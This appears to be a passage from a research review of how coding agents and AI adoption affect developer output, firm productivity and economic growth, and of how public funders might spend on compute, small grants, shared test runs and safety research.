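Code review became the constraint. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers reviewed 84% of pull requests.

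A rough calculation shows how much the company depended on lighter review. Its staff gave written comments on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before (0.21 × 3.1 / 0.39). If they could not have commented on more, and the company had still required comments on 39% of pull requests, total output could have risen only 1.7-fold. Because the number of active developers grew by about half, output per developer could have risen only about 13%.

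Lighter review did no obvious harm. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, and AI-written changes were not followed by fixes unusually often. But these measures would miss slow damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. AI reviewers also may not reduce the burden on the people who remain responsible. In a developer survey described in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), those who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up. One company, StrongDM, has gone further than lighter review by instructing its agents that humans must not review code.

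He and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound for the industry, because few companies have unlimited AI budgets and so much new code. The result is also about pull requests, which may or may not have made the product more valuable.

### From code to software that people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the effect further towards the user. They combined public records from GitHub, the main website for sharing code, with Microsoft's data on who used its AI tools. Their sample covers more than 100,000 developers and three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that complete a task alone.

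Developers often try a new tool when they are about to be busy, which could make the tool look more effective than it is. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a similar developer who was active on the same date one year earlier, when fewer people had AI tools. They also tested two tools that don't use AI and found very small effects, which suggests that the matching mostly worked.

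| Stage of production | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3× |

The gain shrinks at every stage. Demirer and colleagues explain this with the same kind of production function that Whitfill and Wu used for AI research. Here the two inputs are the output of the previous stage and the effort, mostly human, needed to turn it into the next. If AI multiplies the previous stage's output by A while that effort stays the same, the next stage's output rises by a factor of

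G = (θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where θ measures how much the next stage depends on the previous one and σ is the elasticity of substitution. They estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Suppose θ is 0.5. Then 2.8 times as many commits would raise the next stage's output by 24%, and an unlimited number would raise it by only 26%. Doubling the human effort as well would raise it 2.3-fold. At that point a firm would gain far more from another reviewer than from a faster coding agent.

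The increase in software releases may not have led to more use. Demirer and colleagues studied the Apple and Google app stores, Chrome's extension store and SourceForge, a site for downloading software. Releases of new apps rose overall from mid-2025, though barely on SourceForge. Yet the total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise on any of the four. Either the extra apps were poor or people hadn't found them, and the data don't show which.

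The headline percentages average each developer's own percentage change, so they can overstate the growth in total output. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%. The study also covers only public code, so it misses most software that firms write for themselves. It tracks developers for about 30 weeks after adoption, and a large project could take longer than that to reach a release. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the gain reached twofold only after nine months of use.

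These human bottlenecks exist partly because agents' capabilities are limited. If agents could reliably judge whether a change was correct and worth having, firms would need less human review. Reorganising work can also relieve the bottlenecks, so the evidence doesn't neatly separate what the models can do from how well firms use them.

### Few firms report higher profits or productivity

In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. Nearly three-quarters of the 6% who reported the largest benefits had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. McKinsey sells advice on such changes, and the comparison doesn't prove that redesign caused the benefits, since well-run companies may be better at both redesigning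 work and benefiting from AI.

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

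Workers' impressions of how much AI speeds them up are unreliable. In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, AI tools made experienced open-source developers 19% slower, though afterwards the developers believed they had been about 20% faster. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools but considers the new data unreliable (METR, 2026). Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do any tasks without AI, which probably biased the measured speed-up downwards. METR thinks AI's effect on developers' speed has probably improved since early 2025. The refusals also show that developers value the tools, whether or not the tools raise their firms' profits.

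### The argument that diffusion is slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, even if capabilities improve quickly. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the slower process of people and organisations adapting to those products. Where mistakes have serious consequences, a firm needs a system that works nearly every time, and it can find out whether a system is that reliable only by using it cautiously in real conditions. Self-driving cars, for example, took many years to get from impressive demonstrations to limited commercial service. Firms also have to retrain staff and reorganise work, and in fields such as medicine they have to satisfy regulators.

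The essay's main historical parallel is factory electrification, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through overhead shafts and belts. Many owners first switched to electricity by replacing the engine with a big electric motor and keeping the shafts. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which let owners arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter single-storey factories, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

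American factories took about 40 years to adopt electric power. Central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving factory machinery in 1899. Their share reached just over half by the early 1920s, when manufacturing productivity rose sharply. Part of the delay was rational, because an owner with a usable steam-powered factory had little reason to tear it down.

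The adoption of coding agents resembles that of electricity in some ways. He and colleagues found the largest gains in newer code, as new factories gained most from electricity, and the software company had to rebuild its review process to keep the extra output. They also compare coding agents to the office computers of the 1970s to 1990s, which proved worthwhile only after firms reorganised around them. But the company's developers were each writing about twice as many pull requests within ten months of being given the target. A firm can start using a coding agent on computers it already owns, and can usually undo a bad change to its software. Adoption will probably be slower in hospitals or factories, so coding agents are a poor guide to the average speed of AI adoption.

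### How users pay for the next model

The growth of AI companies' revenue is evidence against the version of this argument that predicts the slowest adoption. Todd put Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year, and customers don't usually keep increasing their spending on a tool they find useless. At the company studied by He and colleagues, spending on Anthropic's Claude Code rose from $42 per developer a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Part of the increase replaced spending on Cursor, an older tool. At the April 2026 rate, a firm with 500 developers would pay about $5 million a year.

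Revenue still measures what users pay rather than what they produce. The same firm's Claude Code spending rose from about $1.60 to $19 per pull request. That could be cheap compared with an engineer's salary, but the firm gains only if the extra pull requests are worth more than the spending on Claude Code plus the cost of review. A fifth of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had already limited their organisation's use of AI, though 60% expected to invest more in the coming year.

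Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also applies less to AI laboratories, which can use their own models immediately. Anthropic was using models in its research before customers could buy them. Laboratories don't have to persuade clients or wait for procurement departments, and their staff understand the tools unusually well. AI research could therefore accelerate while most firms are still learning to use older models.

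AI laboratories buy chips with money from users, or from investors who expect users to pay. They use some of those chips to serve customers and the rest to train models and run experiments. If the next model is better, customers buy more of it. OpenAI's commitment to roughly triple its compute spending in 2026 is hard to justify without rapid growth in paid use. If firms stopped finding enough value in AI to increase their spending, compute would probably grow more slowly, though investors could cover the gap for a while.

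Using coding agents also produces data on the quality of their suggestions, such as whether programmers accept, edit or reject them and whether the code later passes tests. In September 2025, Cursor reported that it had improved its autocomplete model by using reinforcement learning on users' responses. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. This method is less useful for decisions whose results take months to appear. OpenAI and Anthropic also say they don't train on business customers' data by default.

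### Fast models and slow economic growth

Revenue can grow tenfold a year with little effect on national output, because it started from almost nothing. Sales of $100 billion a year would be about 0.3% of the American economy. A large improvement in one kind of work also does little to raise total output if other work stays the same.

Demirer and colleagues cite a formula from the economist Charles Jones for the most that automation can raise output. If AI fully automates tasks that account for a share s of spending and makes their output unlimited, total output rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s), assuming an elasticity of substitution of one half between tasks. The table shows the extra growth this maximum implies at two speeds of adoption.

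| Share of tasks automated | Largest rise in output | Extra growth per year over 10 years | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05× | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 1.25× | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 2× | 7.2% | 2.3% |
| 80% | 5× | 17.5% | 5.5% |

A forecast of economic growth therefore depends on how quickly the best models improve, how many kinds of work AI can take over, and how long firms take to adopt it. Forecasters often define explosive growth as output rising by more than 30% a year. By this formula, ten years of such growth would require automating about 93% of all tasks, including most physical work, so even perfect coding agents could not produce it alone. The formula leaves out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research in medicine, energy or robotics. That would keep making the remaining tasks more productive, and output could pass the ceiling.

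Executives currently expect far less. Those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% over three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year. They may be wrong, since most had seen little effect so far and the survey predates the strongest agents of 2026. But even if AI research accelerated rapidly, that wouldn't immediately prove them wrong, because their firms would still have to put the new models to use.

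Growth statistics could also overstate AI's effect on productivity. Building data centres counts as output as soon as construction begins, so AI can raise measured growth before its users become any more productive.

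## What the limits imply for research funding

Companies buy chips and hire researchers when they expect customers or investors to pay for the results. A public funder can also pay for work that nobody can sell, such as testing a method and publishing a negative result. The limits on OpenAI's progress may therefore be a poor guide to what a government should buy. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so a few hundred million dollars of public money would hardly change its pace, but it could greatly help researchers who have almost no chips.

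### If compute is the limit

The obvious response is to buy chips and let researchers apply for time on them. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the pilot of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. In September 2026, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which applies AI to science, offered $293 million in a single call for proposals in March.

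Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. In 2025 the government planned to expand the whole resource twentyfold by 2030. By October 2025 the European Union had chosen 19 "AI factories", which give companies and researchers access to public supercomputers. They are part of a programme of about €10 billion. The EU also proposed a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each.

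Isambard-AI's yearly capacity is easy to estimate. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and 35% of that is a good rate in practice. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the machine could perform

5,448 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 6 × 10^25 operations

In a year, Isambard-AI could supply 12% of the estimated training compute of Grok 4, so it would need more than eight years to repeat that run, even with no other users. A gigafactory with 100,000 similar chips could do it in under six months.

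In a 2024 survey cited by Allen and Taufer, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics chips at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models and found that universities' share of the most compute-intensive ones fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. In papers at a leading 2021 conference, teams with industry authors reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams did. In 2025, companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models and universities produced one on their own, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

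Publicly funded chips can't close this gap. Stanford HAI estimates the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100 chips, and Isambard-AI has about 0.03% of that. New national supercomputers may also mostly help universities that are already well equipped, since researchers at the most research-intensive American universities used roughly three-quarters of the computing time on shared national resources from 2014 to 2023.

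More chips may not lead to more influential research. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) argues this about papers at leading language-processing conferences, although it also cites a 2025 study that linked more chips to more citations. But citations are a weak measure of whether developers use an idea.

### If good ideas are the limit

A funder who thinks insight is scarce should make many small grants, including some for work that needs few chips. Muon, an optimizer that came out of a public speed contest, shows that a useful discovery can be cheap. But the US National Science Foundation made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 fiscal year, even though its total funding held steady, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%.

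Universities played a modest role, according to records of where adopted methods came from. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) traced the innovations in the ten largest publicly documented language models up to mid-2023. Google's innovations were the most widely adopted, followed by OpenAI's at about a third of Google's rate, and then Meta's and DeepMind's. This ranking covers only companies, so it omits methods that universities developed alone.

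Universities produced seven of the 36 pre-training innovations on Barnett's list, and six of those took less than 10^21 operations to develop, which four H100s could perform in about eight days. Companies produced the other 29, and 17 of those took more than 10^21 operations. So academics have contributed methods that leading developers use, but nearly all of those methods took little compute to develop. Universities' true share is probably somewhat higher, because developers tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek, for example, developed five of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3.

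Small grants can't pay for ideas like the Chinchilla correction, whose experiments took about 10^23 operations. The largest companies may also benefit most from the ideas a funder does pay for, because the most important gains grow with compute. That is a bigger problem if the funder wants to help universities compete than if it wants better AI for everyone.

### Whether small developers catch up anyway

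Funders might not need to close the compute gap if its effects shrink by themselves. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) makes this case. It compares a leading developer, whose spending on training grows every year, with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000. Both start with the same budget and benefit equally from cheaper chips and better algorithms.

After t years, the difference between their losses is

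gap = 0.85 × [(g_a × g_h)^(−0.155t) − (g_a × g_h × g_i)^(−0.155t)]

Here g_a is yearly algorithmic progress (2.8-fold), g_h is the yearly improvement in computation per dollar (1.4-fold) and g_i is the yearly growth in the leader's spending (3.57-fold). The exponent 0.155 comes from a Chinchilla-type scaling law, and 0.85 is each developer's starting loss above the floor. The leader pulls ahead at first, but its returns diminish until the small developer, still on the steep part of the curve, begins to catch up.

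| Years | Leader's spending ÷ small developer's | Gap in loss | Leader's longest task ÷ small developer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 3.3 | 70 | 0.20 (peak) | 1.9 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.09 | 7 |
| 20 | 110 billion | 0.01 | 52 |

By year 20, the leader would be spending about $110 trillion on a training run, roughly the world's annual output. Its spending would stop growing long before that, but Gundlach and colleagues find that stopping the growth after five years makes little difference to the gap.

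The rate of shared algorithmic progress matters more. If it were 1.1-fold a year, the lowest estimate discussed earlier, the gap would peak at 0.40 after seven years. The scaling exponent also matters. Kaplan and colleagues' lower exponent would delay the peak to nine or ten years.

The last column of the table compares the same models by the longest task they finish half the time. If a model fails at each step of a task with probability ε, it completes n steps with probability (1 − ε)^n, so this longest task has about 0.69/ε steps. If ε is proportional to how far the loss is above its floor, the small developer's error rate gets ever closer to the leader's in absolute terms, but the leader's longest task becomes ever longer compared with the small developer's.

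*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from an overlapping team, proves that the gap always closes eventually on a measure with an upper limit, such as a test score out of 100. On a measure without a limit, subject to some conditions on its shape, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log log C, where C is compute. Time horizons seem to grow much faster than that. A hospital that needs a model to sort records with 99% accuracy can wait for a cheap one, but a laboratory that wants an agent to run the longest possible research project will keep needing the leader's model.

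The original argument also assumes that every developer gets the same algorithms. If companies keep their best methods secret, smaller developers fall further behind. Fogelson and colleagues note that these developers still catch up in the long run on limited measures, as long as some progress is shared. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) adds that laggards must direct their investment at the abilities where they are behind. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that a tiny lead can be worth a lot in zero-sum fields such as algorithmic trading.

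Gundlach and colleagues' own evidence is mixed. Models in a fixed price range have moved much closer to the best ones on a broad knowledge test. With the number of parameters fixed instead, the gap seemed constant or growing, and Gundlach and colleagues call the data inconclusive. They are also unsure whether their argument holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which now matter a great deal. The argument seems a reasonable basis for expecting cheap models to become good enough for many uses, but a weak one for telling universities to wait for them. Researchers who wait can study only what companies could do years earlier.

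### Testing ideas at the middle scale

A few chips are enough for a first test of a new training method. But if the method's gain may change with model size, a researcher with four chips can't tell whether a method that disappoints in a small model would do better in a large one. The table shows how long larger tests take on H100s running at 35% of peak speed. Many university chips are slower than H100s, so tests at universities would often take longer.

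| Test | Operations | Four H100s | A tenth of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10^20 | 20 hours | 9 minutes |
| Medium | 10^21 | 8 days | 1.5 hours |
| Large | 10^22 | 83 days | 15 hours |
| One of DeepSeek's larger tests for DeepSeek-V3 | 7 × 10^22 | 19 months | 4 days |
| All experiments in the Chinchilla paper | 1.05 × 10^23 | 2.4 years | 6 days |

Public compute looks most useful for experiments much smaller than a frontier training run. The public supercomputer Isambard-AI would need eight years to train Grok 4, but it could repeat all the Chinchilla experiments more than 500 times in a year.

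A funder could use some of this capacity for shared test runs. Researchers would submit methods, and a permanent team would train each one with 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 operations and compare it with a well-tuned standard recipe. The three runs would take about 8,800 chip-hours, or $18,000 at $2 an hour. The disputes over Muon suggest it is wise to try ten settings at every size, which would raise this to about $180,000. Testing a hundred methods a year would cost $18 million, around half of NSF's award for the NAIRR centre, and use less than a fifth of Isambard-AI's annual capacity.

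DataComp-LM, a 2024 project that compared collections of training text under standard recipes, is a partial precedent. It is also the only university innovation on Barnett's list that took more than 10^21 operations.

Such tests would detect large changes much more reliably than small ones. A gain that grows as C^0.42, like the rough estimate for the Transformer, would rise sevenfold between 10^20 and 10^22 operations. One that grows as C^0.05 would rise by only 26%, which differences in tuning could easily hide. Even the largest test would be 50,000 times smaller than Grok 4's training run. Leading companies probably run similar tests already, so new ones would mainly benefit people who can't see those companies' results.

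Public reporting of failures would make each test more valuable. If one idea in twenty works and researchers publish only successes, other teams will keep repeating the nineteen failures. A funder could require every team that uses publicly funded chips to register its experiments in advance and report all the results. Companies have little reason to report failures voluntarily, because doing so would save their competitors money. But a badly tuned test could make a good method look ineffective, so each report would need to include the model sizes and settings the team tried.

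Grants for measuring algorithmic progress would be cheaper still. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, an MIT paper, relied on philanthropic money, some support from Microsoft and a university computing centre. Its estimate of the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 fell from 6,930-fold to 3,360-fold between versions. Such a large revision matters for forecasts of runaway growth, so a few million dollars for larger experiments would be well spent. Barnett suggests comparing what each innovation cost to develop with how much compute it later saved, and interviewing researchers about how much compute their failures used. Public experiments would still reveal little about leading companies' secret methods and post-training.

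### If engineering or adoption is the limit

If engineering is scarce, public money should pay for engineers as well as computers. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that large clusters need dedicated specialists, whereas individual students or small teams do much of the academic work in machine learning. Barnett lists nine methods for spreading training across many chips, and companies developed eight of them. A national centre could employ permanent engineers to get academic projects running on thousands of chips. However, it would have to compete with AI companies' salaries, and those companies already have strong reasons to solve these engineering problems and often publish the resulting software.

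Public funding can do less to speed adoption by developers, because companies quickly adopt methods that clearly save them money. Funding independent tests could help by showing which published methods work in larger models.

To support adoption by users, a funder could pay for trials in hospitals, schools and government offices, and for the staff time needed to reorganise work around AI. Buying the tool isn't enough, as shown by the software company whose human reviewers couldn't keep up with its coding agents. The Genesis Mission call also supports adoption, since it pays scientists to use AI in their own fields. Allen and Taufer say its first deadline, about six weeks after it opened, may favour institutions with established teams. The case for subsidising private firms is weak, because a firm that gains from AI can pay for it.

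### Whether public money should speed up AI at all

All of these choices assume that faster progress is good. Barnett, who works at MIRI, thinks it is probably worth giving up some speed for safer and less destabilising development, while accepting that this would also delay AI's benefits. Companies already spend heavily to make models more capable, and a published improvement helps careless developers as much as careful ones.

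The catch-up model gives a rough idea of the risk. Suppose a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, takes a million times the starting effective compute. At the default growth rates, the leader reaches it after 5.2 years and the $1,000 developer after 10.1. Gundlach and colleagues call the period when only large developers have such an ability a "governance window", because governments can then regulate a few companies instead of everyone. If shared algorithmic progress were 5.6-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold, the window would shrink from 4.9 years to 2.6.

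No university programme is likely to double the pace of algorithmic progress, so the effect of any one grant would be small. Some public research on efficiency would also bring forward medical and scientific benefits. But the objection does weaken the case for shared test runs, because they would be most useful when they identified a method that makes large models much better. A funder could reduce the risk by reviewing proposals before testing them and withholding details in rare cases, though this would make the research less open.

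The alternative is to direct public compute towards safety. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend giving priority to research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), safety and security, which companies may neglect because much of the benefit goes to others. This work often needs a finished model rather than a new training run, but a university may not have enough chips to run one. Storing DeepSeek's V4-Pro at one byte per parameter takes at least 20 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A typical academic with four chips can't load it, whereas Isambard-AI could run hundreds of copies.

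Safety research is not always distinct from capability research. Training on human feedback began partly as safety research and then helped turn language models into popular products. Even so, testing whether a model deceives its users seems much less likely to speed up the field than finding a better optimiser.

Outside researchers would need more than chips to study the most capable models, because companies keep those models on their own servers. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore also propose controlled access for outside researchers and audits by independent organisations. Governments, as large potential customers of AI companies, could require such access in their contracts. This might help safety research more than another thousand chips would.
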